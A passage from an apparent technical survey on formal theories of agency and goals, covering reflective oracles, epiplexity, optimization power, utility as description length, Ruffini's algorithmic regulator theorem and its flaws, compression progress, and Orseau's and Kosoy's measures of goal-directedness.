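Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed a more ambitious repair, reflective oracles, in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of machines that may use the oracle themselves. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely to print 1 than 0, then do the opposite of the answer. A definite "yes" or "no" would be false, so the oracle answers at random, with equal probabilities. The machine then prints 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. This randomness removes the contradiction that makes Legg's opposite sequence possible.

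An AIXI built on a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain a copy of it. Wyeth and Hutter regard this approach as excellent and perhaps underappreciated. One reflective oracle is computable in the limit, meaning a program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers until they are right, although no one can tell when that has happened. The approach still assumes unlimited computation, and it is unclear how such an agent would treat changes that make it smarter.

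Another proposal, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own future actions and plans only one step ahead. Its guarantees require its set of hypotheses about itself to include an optimal policy, and reflective oracles can provide such a set. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further by treating the agent as only some of the bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this approach yields a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

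### What a fast observer can learn

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called a seed, into a long string that passes every fast test for randomness. Suppose it turns 256 random bits into a million. The long string's complexity is at most 256 bits plus the length of the generator, and it is low even by Levin's Kt, which also counts running time. But someone who sees only the output may have to try up to 2^256 seeds to predict what comes next. Such generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, a conjecture on which much of cryptography relies.

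*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for observers with limited time by adding a time limit T to the two-part code. The measure considers all programs that can draw samples from a probability model and compute its probabilities within T steps, and selects the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss on the data. The length of this program is the epiplexity of the data source, which measures the structure the observer can extract. Its expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

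Suppose that a program that models the generator's output as flips of a fair coin takes 100 bits. It leaves a loss of a million bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A program that contains the generator and tries every seed might take 5,000 bits and leave a loss of only 256, but it is far too slow for the observer to run. The observer has to use the coin program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy is a million. Without a time limit, the best model would have a total of about 5,256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that pseudorandom data have nearly the maximum entropy and almost no structure for any observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.

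Sophistication also separates structure from noise, but it assumes unlimited computation. Because a highly sophisticated string must be highly complex, Chaitin's theorem implies that no formal system can prove that a specific string has a sophistication much above L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, whereas leading AI models contain terabytes of information. Strong results are still hard to prove when computation time is limited, as it is for epiplexity. The theorem by Finzi and colleagues guarantees only that epiplexity can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is about 20 for a million bits. Evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

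One experiment uses elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A rule determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. For each of three rules, Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied the rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

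| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | quickly reaches its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | looks random | does not fall | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | partly predictable patterns | falls slowly | medium | high |

The three programs have almost the same length, and each exactly determines the final row from the first. A model with limited time learns almost nothing from rule 30 but a great deal from rule 54, and the programs' complexity does not reflect this difference.

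One can estimate epiplexity by adding up how far the loss during training exceeds the final loss. If successive batches of data take 10, 6 and 4 bits to encode, and the final model would need 4 bits for each, the estimate is 6 + 2 + 0 = 8 bits. This method is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Finzi and colleagues also use a stricter method that encodes the training run itself. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data in the same order.

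A short program creates almost no new information for an observer with unlimited computation, even when it derives theorems from axioms, but it can create a lot for an observer with limited time. For example, the pseudorandom generator adds nearly a million bits of entropy to its seed, and 48 steps of rule 54 create structure that takes a model a long time to learn.

More computing power can also make this structure unnecessary. In an experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly had to learn the moving patterns and how they collide, and the estimated epiplexity rose as they received more computation. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows became the better choice. It probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, and the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped. The moving patterns were useful only to an observer without enough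 computation to simulate the rule. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon for natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure.

High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity, because the model had to work out how the game could have reached that position. Models trained this way were later much better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

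## Pursuing a goal as making the world easier to describe

A predictor can shorten the description of its data only by finding a better model, but an agent can also change the data. Someone who sorts a shuffled pack of cards leaves it in an order that takes only a few words to describe, and several researchers have asked whether pursuing a goal always works this way. The answer differs greatly depending on whether we measure the description's length with a code based on the goal itself or with the universal complexity K.

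### Counting bits of success

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts how far an outcome beats chance. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and the probability of each one when nobody tries to influence the result. The optimization power of an outcome is then

−log (probability, by chance, of an outcome at least as good).

With eight equally likely outcomes, forcing the best one takes −log(1/8) = 3 bits of optimization power. Forcing the second best takes −log(2/8) = 2 bits, and the worst takes none.

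One of Yudkowsky's examples is a switch that decides whether the world survives and is equally likely to be in either position. An agent that forces the switch into the position that saves the world removes 1 bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, the agent must release at least as much entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but it doesn't care about the photon. An agent can therefore bring order to the things it cares about while the world as a whole becomes more disordered.

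The measure does not reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. Reaching the second best seems a greater achievement if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the optimization power is the same in both cases. The measure also does not reflect effort. Pressing a button that creates the best possible world counts as far more optimization power than pressing one that delivers a taco, although both take the same effort.

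### A code for every utility function

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) starts from utilities instead of a ranking. Let u be any utility function over a finite number of states, and give each state x the probability

Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u over all the states, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the best code for Q, the length of the codeword for x is

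−log Q(x) = log Z − u(x).

Each extra unit of utility makes the codeword one bit shorter, and log Z is the same for every state. Now suppose that an action leads to the states with probabilities P. Averaging over P gives

expected code length = log Z − expected utility.

The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the one with the shortest expected code. Conversely, any code that covers all the states defines a utility function, u(x) = log Q(x).

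Wentworth illustrates the idea with the example of building a house. Suppose there are four possible states: a finished house with utility 3, a half-built house with utility 2, and a pile of lumber and a heap of ashes, each with utility 1. The values of 2^u are 8, 4, 2 and 2, so Z is 16 and log Z is 4. The codewords are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long.

The expected code length is also the sum of the entropy of P, which measures how uncertain the result is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, which measures how much P differs from Q. The table shows both terms for four actions. Careless building leads to the four states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the same as in Q.

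| Action | Expected utility | Expected code length | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build carefully: always a finished house | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Build carelessly: same probabilities as Q | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Leave it to chance: each state equally likely | 1.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Start a fire: always ashes | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Utility and code length add up to 4 in every row. Careful building is the best action because it removes all the uncertainty, even though careless building matches Q perfectly.

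Wentworth describes pursuing a goal as making the world look like a particular model. This description is exact when no action can change the entropy, because then only the divergence varies. Adding variables can always produce this case. Suppose three coin tosses decide everything random in the example, happen whatever the builder does, and count as part of the world. Every action then has an entropy of 3 bits, and the divergences become 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. These are the expected code lengths from the original table, so adding the tosses changes the interpretation but not the ranking of the actions.

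### What the goal's own code leaves out

The equivalence holds for every goal, so it does not imply that agents prefer simple worlds. For example, someone might want a row of a million black and white pebbles to match one particular record of coin tosses, s. Their code might give s a codeword of 1 bit and every other pattern a codeword of about a million bits. But K(s) is still about a million, and any description of the code must also specify s. When x = s in the inequality K(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + K(Q) + constant, K(Q) accounts for almost all of the million bits. A goal can therefore give short codewords to the states it favours even if the goal itself has a very long description.

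The number of bits saved also depends on the scale of the utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that switching to code lengths only reverses the sign of the utilities and adds a constant. Doubling every utility in the house example doesn't change the builder's choices, but turning lumber into a house then saves 4 bits instead of 2. Without a common scale, it is therefore meaningless to compare two agents by the bits each saves in its own code. Optimization power avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of outcomes.

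In a comment on Wentworth's essay, the user localdeity objects that success may barely shorten the description. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a randomly chosen quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Specifying one state takes 100 bits, or 99.58 if it is known to be one the person likes. Success therefore saves less than half a bit, however much the person hates the other states. Specifying the goal itself takes about 10^30 bits, because a random quarter of 2^100 states has no pattern.

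Wentworth replies that this is an advantage of the approach. The person is easy to satisfy, and satisfying them leaves almost every option open to everyone else. The 0.42 bits measure how much success narrows the possibilities. The saving in the person's own code depends on the scale of their utilities. If an acceptable state is worth 40 units more than a hated one, moving from a random state to an acceptable one saves 10 bits on average.

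Two targets of the same size can take different amounts of work to reach. In another of localdeity's examples, a wall has ten rows of ten compartments, and ten heavy rocks must fill either the bottom row or the top row. Only one arrangement satisfies each goal, but filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth answers that energy is a limited resource with other uses, so the calculation should include everything else the agent could have done with that energy. This makes the comparison more sensible, but it also requires a utility function and a code for the rest of the world.

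The derivation also requires Z to be finite. If every paperclip adds one unit of utility and there is no limit to the number of paperclips, Z is infinite and Q does not exist. Another commenter, Sonata Green, argues that each extra paperclip has to make the codeword shorter, so if the codeword for no paperclips has 50 bits, the available lengths run out after 50 paperclips.

Wentworth solves this by setting a limit on the number of paperclips and then raising it. With a limit of 1,000, the codeword for n paperclips has about 1,001 − n bits, so the codeword for 3 has 998 bits and the codeword for 5 has 996. With a limit of a million, they have 999,998 and 999,996 bits. The lengths grow without bound as the limit rises, but the difference stays at 2 bits. Without a limit, there is no actual code, and only these differences are meaningful. They are enough to compare two definite outcomes, but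 they do not make infinite expected utilities finite, so de Blanc's theorem still applies.

### Regulators and models

Sonata Green also asks about a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible, since every extra hole makes the wall more complex. Wentworth answers that the goal's code can give smooth walls even longer codewords. If K measures success instead, the code no longer depends on the goal, and a smooth wall scores better than one with an irregular pattern of holes whatever the builder wants. Giulio Ruffini measures success with K in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025). He asks whether a successful regulator, meaning anything that keeps part of a system under control, such as a thermostat, must contain a model of the system.

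Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They defined a good regulator as one that minimizes the entropy of the outcome and is no more complicated than necessary, and concluded that its action is a function of the system's state. For example, suppose a system can be in state 1, 2 or 3, and the outcome is the sum of the state and the regulator's action. To keep the outcome at 4, the regulator must respond with 3, 2 or 1 respectively, so its action reflects the state. But a constant action is also a function of the state, so a regulator that always does the same thing can count as a model. Critics have objected that the definitions are loose and that the proof does not clearly support the slogan. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* defends the mathematical result as "pretty neat".

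The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved in the 1970s, is more precise. Under this principle, a controller that must perfectly cancel a whole class of disturbances has to contain a copy of the process that generates them. The result is strongest for linear systems whose laws do not change over time. Suppose that a room loses heat at a constant rate. A controller that heats in proportion to the current error stops heating when the error reaches zero, so the room settles slightly below the target temperature. A controller that also keeps a running total of past errors can continue to heat when the current error is zero. The running total is its internal model of a constant disturbance. The controller needs an oscillator to cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave.

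Ruffini's version drops the requirements of linearity and perfect control. The world W and the regulator R are programs that exchange symbols for a fixed number of steps. The readout x is what the world prints when the regulator is on, and y is what it prints when a null regulator sends only zeros. The gap is

Δ = K(y) − K(x),

and R is a good regulator if Δ is positive. A simple thermostat that switches the heating on and off never holds the temperature perfectly steady, so it fails the test of the internal model principle. It still passes Ruffini's test if the temperature record is more compressible with the thermostat than without it. In practice, one would replace K with the size of a compressed file. R contains a model of W if their algorithmic mutual information I(W:R) is positive, which means that knowing R shortens the description of W.

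### The theorem line by line

Ruffini's main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of any particular world and regulator, given the readout:

Pr(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^I(W:R) × 2^-Δ,

where C is a constant. The proof has four steps.

1. Under the universal prior, the pair has a weight of about 2^-K(W,R). By the coding theorem, all the programs that print x have a total weight of about 2^-K(x). Bayes' rule therefore gives the pair a probability of about 2^(K(x) − K(W,R)).
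2. By the definition of mutual information, K(W,R) equals K(W) + K(R) − I(W:R).
3. Running W with the null regulator prints y, so K(W) is at least K(y) minus a constant. After this substitution, the exponent is at most I(W:R) − Δ − K(R), plus a constant.
4. Since 2^-K(R) is never more than 1, Ruffini drops it, which leaves the theorem.

Ruffini then infers the main claim, that the total probability of all pairs with I(W:R) ≤ Δ − k is at most a constant times 2^-k. By this bound, a regulator that produces a gap of 1,000 bits would almost certainly carry nearly 1,000 bits of information about the world.

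The four steps are correct, but they do not support this inference. One problem is the dropped term. A regulator cannot share more information with the world than it contains, so I(W:R) is at most K(R) plus a constant. If the term stays in, 2^(I(W:R) − K(R)) never exceeds a constant, and the limit is about 2^-Δ for every pair, including those in which the regulator has a perfect model of the world. The gap therefore does not single out pairs with little shared information. Without the term, every shared bit doubles the limit, so a regulator wrongly appears able to make up for a large gap by sharing information with the world.

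The other problem is that a small limit on the probability of each pair does not limit their total probability, because there are infinitely many pairs. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket may have a one-in-a-million chance, but one of them still wins. The inference needs an argument about the sum, and Ruffini does not give one.

### A world with an off switch

A world with an off switch shows that the main claim is false. Ruffini's appendix contains a similar case, a world that multiplies some complicated sequence by the regulator's signal. A regulator that sends only zeros silences this world without containing any information about the sequence. However, the null regulator also sends only zeros, so the two readouts are identical and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero for another world in the appendix, which falls silent if the regulator's signal begins with enough zeros.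 A proper test needs a world that is switched off by a signal other than zeros.

Suppose the world prints a stored record of a million coin tosses when it receives zeros, but prints only zeros when it receives ones. The regulator always sends ones. Turning the regulator on reduces the complexity of the readout from about a million bits to almost nothing. The regulator's program is only a few bits long, so it can contain only a few bits of information about the world.

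In a contrasting case, the regulator has its own copy of the tosses. The world again stores a million tosses, but it prints a 0 when the regulator's signal matches the current toss and a 1 when it doesn't. The null regulator sends only zeros, so the world prints the record unchanged. The regulator with the copy sends it toss by toss, so the world prints only zeros. This world and regulator therefore produce exactly the same readouts as the previous pair.

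| Approximate length in bits | Off switch | Matching record |
|---|---|---|
| World, K(W) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Regulator, K(R) | a few | 1,000,000 |
| Shared information, I(W:R) | a few at most | 1,000,000 |
| Both together, K(W,R) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gap, Δ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The probability of a pair depends on K(W,R), which is a million bits plus a few short instructions in both cases, so the two pairs are about equally probable. The large gap therefore gives no reason to prefer the regulator that contains a record of the tosses. Ruffini's theorem holds for both pairs, but it gives only an upper limit on each probability, not an estimate of it. That limit is about 2^-1,000,000 for the off switch and about 1 for the matching record.

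The same reasoning applies to any gap with a simple readout x. Every explanation of the silent and noisy runs has to produce y, so it must be at least about K(y) bits long. A world with an off switch matches this length to within a constant. Given both observations, explanations with an off switch therefore keep at least a fixed share of the total probability, however large the gap becomes. Under the headline claim, their share should instead shrink to about 2^-Δ.

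A good regulator does need information in some kinds of world. In the world with the matching record, every signal leads to a different readout. Fewer than 2^21 of the 2^1,000,000 possible signals can lead to a readout with a complexity of 20 bits or less, so a regulator that knows nothing about the record has practically no chance of success. Ruffini also discusses such worlds, and acknowledges that a single pair of runs cannot prove that the regulator and the world share information. To infer from a regulator's success that it has a model, one must also know that the world cannot easily be silenced, and one cannot learn this from the gap.

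Ruffini's 2026 version of *The Algorithmic Regulator*, published in the journal *Entropy*, keeps the theorem and the headline claim, and still drops the term. It also proposes a way to find agents in systems such as the Game of Life, by trying different boundaries between agent and environment and choosing those with the largest gap. A jammed switch that happened to keep a noisy machine quiet could pass this test.

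Ruffini also argues that a good regulator behaves as if it were minimizing K(x). By the coding theorem, the universal prior favors simpler strings, making x about 2^Δ times as probable as y. This holds for any two strings, whatever produced them. By the same reasoning, a power cut that silences a radio would also behave as if it were minimizing complexity. Ruffini calls the result a representation and does not claim that the regulator performs such a calculation.

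### The dark room and the reward for learning

An agent that minimized the complexity of its observations would look for an empty room and turn off the light. A million consecutive black images have a very short description, and almost anything else it did would make its observations more complex. This is the dark room objection to theories that reduce all goals to prediction or compression. Leon Lang raises it in a review of Wentworth's essay, asking why people would not sit in the dark if their brains only tried to predict the world.

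One answer is that the code already contains the agent's preferences. Other readers of the essay note that Wentworth's expected code length also appears in active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that agents act to make their observations match the ones they prefer. For someone who prefers food and company, a dark room has a long codeword. In Friston's theory, agents also value gaining information, which gives them a reason to explore. This answers the objection only by putting the goal into the code, so compression does not explain where the goal comes from.

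The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding compression progress instead. The reward is the number of bits by which learning shortens the total description of the agent's data, including the description of its model. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers.

| What the agent watches | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 30 | 30 | 0 |
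| Static on a screen | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A film in an unfamiliar language | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |

An agent rewarded for having the shortest description of what it observes chooses a dark room, while one rewarded for surprise watches television static forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. An agent rewarded for compression progress, meaning improvement in how well it can compress what it observes, prefers a film until it has learned all it can from it.

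An agent can measure its compression progress only after learning, but it must choose what to study beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They encode a string in two parts, a model and the remaining information needed to reconstruct the string, and gradually allow longer models. Usually, each bit added to the model shortens the second part by only one bit, so the total length stays the same. A breakthrough is a longer model that reduces the total length.

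Suppose that the last breakthrough came with a model of m bits and that the best models of up to t bits have produced no breakthrough since. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length and prove that the probability of any further breakthrough is about 2^-(t − m). If m is 100 and t is 200, this is 2^-100. The exponent is exact only up to a multiple of the logarithm of the string's length. For a string of a million bits, the error could be 20 bits or several times as much, so the theorem is of little use for short periods of stagnation.

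The amount of progress to expect depends on the prior. Suppose the best description so far has 1,000 bits and t is 200. If strings are random apart from their length, a further breakthrough saves about 2 bits on average. Under the universal prior, it saves about 400 bits, half the distance between 1,000 and 200, and is about 800 times as likely. Expected progress is therefore about 160,000 times as large. Under a prior that also penalizes running time, almost no further progress is likely, because in the theory the time needed for later breakthroughs is on the scale of the Busy Beaver function. No physical computer could run for that long, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber report the same general trends in experiments with small programs on three simple types of universal computer.

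In this theory, how recent the last breakthrough was matters far more than the size or number of past breakthroughs. Many practical methods for curious agents instead rely mainly on the size of the latest improvement. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge that the content of the data can also guide an agent, since an experienced agent may recognize a mathematical proof or a source of noise. They treat such knowledge as a more specific prior.

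Compression progress keeps an agent out of the dark room, but it is one particular goal, similar to curiosity. A builder with no other motive would lose interest in a finished house after learning everything about it, or might never finish it if there were nothing new to learn from the last stages. The utility function in the four-state example, by contrast, always gives the finished house the same 1-bit codeword.

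## When a goal is the shorter description of behaviour

A builder's goal can shorten the description of both the finished house and the builder's actions. An observer who knows that a neighbour wants to catch the 8:15 train can predict a long series of movements, from the front door to the platform, without knowing anything about muscles or nerves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of minds on such predictions. Several researchers have since turned his account into a measurement, in which a system has a goal if the goal describes its behaviour in fewer bits than a description of its mechanism does.

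### Real patterns

Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance is to assume that it will work as its designer intended. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether such beliefs and desires are real. He bases his answer on Chaitin's account of randomness as incompressibility. A pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than the raw data, whether or not anyone can find that description.

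The main example is a picture of 900 dots that shows five black bars on a white background, with some of the dots flipped at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. A shorter description gives the bars and then corrects the errors. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code for the corrections takes about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern. The code has to treat the errors as tosses of a biased coin, because listing the positions of the 225 wrong dots separately would take about 10 bits each, or about 2,250 bits in total. If half the dots are wrong, describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern has disappeared, even though the same program printed the picture.

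The same data can contain several real patterns. Suppose Jones predicts the dots from the bars alone and expects many errors, while Brown has found a complicated regularity in the errors and makes fewer mistakes. Both would make money by betting on the next dot. Under the minimum description length principle, the better rule would be the one that is shorter when the corrections for its errors are included. Dennett leaves the choice to the observer, because a crude rule that is quick to apply may be more useful than an accurate one that is slow.

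The intentional stance has its greatest advantage with complicated systems. In principle, someone could build a universal computer inside the Game of Life and program it to play chess. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10^13 cells for a pattern containing such a computer. Predicting the computer's next move from the rule for single cells means following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who knows that the pattern plays chess only has to look for a good move. Much of this saving is in calculation rather than program length. The rule is very short, so anyone who has the starting pattern has a complete description of everything that follows. The goal saves bits only for an observer who doesn't know the starting pattern.

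Dennett also imagines two people who predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing different beliefs and desires to her. Their accounts are equally compact and have been equally accurate, but one person predicts that she will kill herself and the other does not. Whoever is wrong can treat the error as noise, as both have had to do before. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which account describes Ella's real beliefs. If the two accounts have the same total length, comparing description lengths does not settle the matter either.

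### A goal for every behaviour

Economists often model a rational agent as one that maximizes expected utility. The classic justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the theorem's four conditions: the agent can compare any two lotteries, its preferences don't form a cycle, small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals, and mixing both lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which one it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

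In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximizing a utility function doesn't show whether an agent has a goal in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the movements it makes and 0 to all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between the theorem's conditions and goals.

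Suppose a shopper pays a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. No utility function that depends only on the fruit and the money fits these choices, but one that rewards the act of swapping does. Levine points out that an agent that trades in circles ends up poorer, so competition may favour agents that maximize a consistent objective. Such selection would be a reason to expect agents that care about outcomes, but the theorem itself does not rule out a shopper who enjoys swapping.

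A more direct repair is to require that a goal have a much shorter description than the policy it explains. This excludes the contrived utility function that rewards whatever a given policy does. One fixed instruction converts the policy into that function, and another recovers the policy by doing whatever the function rewards, so the two have the same complexity up to a constant. An observer can always describe twitching as the pursuit of such a goal, but this description saves at most a few bits.

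### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It defines a device as a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal combined with a procedure for pursuing it. The method builds a weighted mixture of devices and another of agents, gives each mixture a prior probability of one half, and uses Bayes' rule to compare how well they predict the system's actions.

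They tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small maze with four balloons. A device responds only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With four moves and six kinds of cell there are 24 situations, so there are 4^24 deterministic devices, and specifying one takes 48 bits. An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons, and specifying which one takes only 2 bits. It makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averages over all values of ε, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect.

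Code lengths are in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In a new situation, the device mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If a situation has occurred n times and the same move has followed every time, that move's probability rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4). A loop through four situations, with six or seven visits to each in 25 steps, therefore takes about 18 nats to encode. For an agent that never errs and always has a single best move, T moves take ln 4 + ln(T + 1) nats, or about 4.4 nats for 20 moves. Each choice between two equally good directions adds 0.7 nats.

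| Path of the triangle | Code length as a device | Code length as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes a slow route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of d nats multiplies the odds by e^d. The straight path favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The slow route favours an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. A longer path can therefore be stronger evidence of a goal than a shorter one, even if it is less efficient.

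The results depend on which goals the observer considers. For the path with a change of direction, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally. Without switching, describing the path as an agent's takes 92.1 nats, and the device becomes the better description. Similarly, the four goals don't include avoiding walls, which someone might attribute to the wall-follower, though that goal wouldn't specify which way to turn.

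For random moves, both codes are longer than the 138.6 nats that a plain list of 100 moves requires, so neither description is useful. But the method has no third option, and it gives the device description a probability of 92 per cent.

### The stone, the thermostat and the Go program

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three examples from Dennett. One is a falling stone. We could describe it as wanting to reach the ground, but this goal doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. Newton's laws predict the whole path, so the stone is a device.

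A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the target", and both predict the same behaviour. Levine describes a test that can distinguish them. If someone connects the thermostat's output to an air conditioner, a drop in temperature makes it turn on the cooling, and the room gets colder still. Only the rule predicts this, so it becomes the better description once the data include the rewired room. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need a model of what its actions cause. Levine reports a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showing that an observer who knows such an agent's goal can recover its causal model from its behaviour. Without further assumptions, however, behaviour alone cannot determine both the goal and the model.

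The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This neural network can choose a move without searching through possible continuations. Describing its mechanism requires a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this standard, a system that only reacts can still be an agent.

The amount of data also affects this comparison. Suppose the network always makes the same move in a given position, each position has 200 legal moves, and the network chooses the best one half of the time. A list of 100 moves takes about 764 bits without a model and about 482 bits with the goal. Suppose also that the network's weights, which predict every move exactly, take 100 million bits. The goal gives the shorter description for up to about 200,000 games of 100 moves each, and the weights give the shorter one after that.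 With enough data, an imperfect agent looks like a device to an observer, unless the description of the goal also includes a short account of the agent's errors.

### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

In the maze, devices are simple reflexes. If the device mixture included every program, the distinction between devices and agents would almost disappear, because one of those programs would contain a goal and a planner and do whatever the planner recommended. Orseau and colleagues note that describing a system as a device would therefore add at most the length of the planner to its description as an agent. They suggest penalising devices for running time. But the penalty would not cover the planning that agents do, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of the goal twice.

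Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, encountered the same difficulty when defining goal-directed intelligence. The definition compares a goal with all the policies that achieve it equally well. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ over environments such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

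K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g,

where D(ζ) is a charge in bits for how much ζ differs from the universal prior. For example, suppose the goal takes 50 bits, the charge for the prior is 30 bits, and no policy shorter than 200 bits does as well as π. Then g is at least 120.

The condition has to cover every policy that performs equally well, because a policy can be longer than its performance requires. An agent that recites the results of a million coin tosses while watering the plants has a very long program, but a short program without the recital waters them equally well, so the tosses add nothing to g.

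The contrived utility function that rewards only π's own behaviour also has a g close to zero. Its complexity is K(π) up to a constant. The condition applies to π itself, since π does as well as π, so K(π) must be at least K(π) + g, up to that constant.

The definition seems at first to give every policy a score near zero. If the goal takes 50 bits to describe and the computable prior takes 30, the instruction "find the best policy for this goal and prior, and follow it" takes 80 bits plus a constant. The resulting policy does at least as well as any other, so g can't exceed the constant. Kosoy offers two ways around this problem.

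One option is to count computation as well as program length. Kosoy's measure adds up the length of a program, the time and memory it needs to prepare a policy, and the time and memory the policy needs to run, each weighted separately. It uses the logarithms of the times, as Levin's Kt does. Suppose that perfect play in some game requires a search of 2^150 steps and that each doubling of the time adds 1 bit. The instruction to play perfectly then has a total about 150 bits higher than the goal's, and if no method has a lower total, a perfect player has a g of about 150. In Nim, by contrast, players take objects from piles, and a simple arithmetical rule always finds a winning move if there is one. A perfect Nim player therefore has a g near zero, as does a thermostat.

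The other way is to use an uncomputable prior, which needs no penalty for computation. D(ζ) is zero for the universal prior, because it measures the difference from that prior. But no program can compute the universal prior, so the instruction to follow the best policy under it is not a program that anyone can run. Kosoy calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if no computable policy does as well, which makes its g infinite. Such a policy must be uncomputable, like AIXI. A computable policy can have a high finite g if matching its performance takes many bits. Legg's lower bound on the complexity of powerful predictors makes this plausible.

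Kosoy intends D(ζ) to prevent people from hiding the policy in the prior, but the original formula fails to do this because it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the universal prior from ζ, which is small whenever ζ gives the universal prior a reasonable share of its weight. For example, a world might reward an agent only while its actions match a list of 10,000 coin tosses. If a prior gives this world a weight of 1,023/1,024 and the universal prior the remaining 1/1,024, its D(ζ) is at most 10 bits. If the goal is simply to collect rewards for 10,000 steps, any policy that does as well as reciting the list must contain nearly all of it. Reciting coin tosses would then have a g of nearly 10,000. Reversing the divergence solves the problem, because D(ζ) for this prior rises to nearly 10,000 bits.

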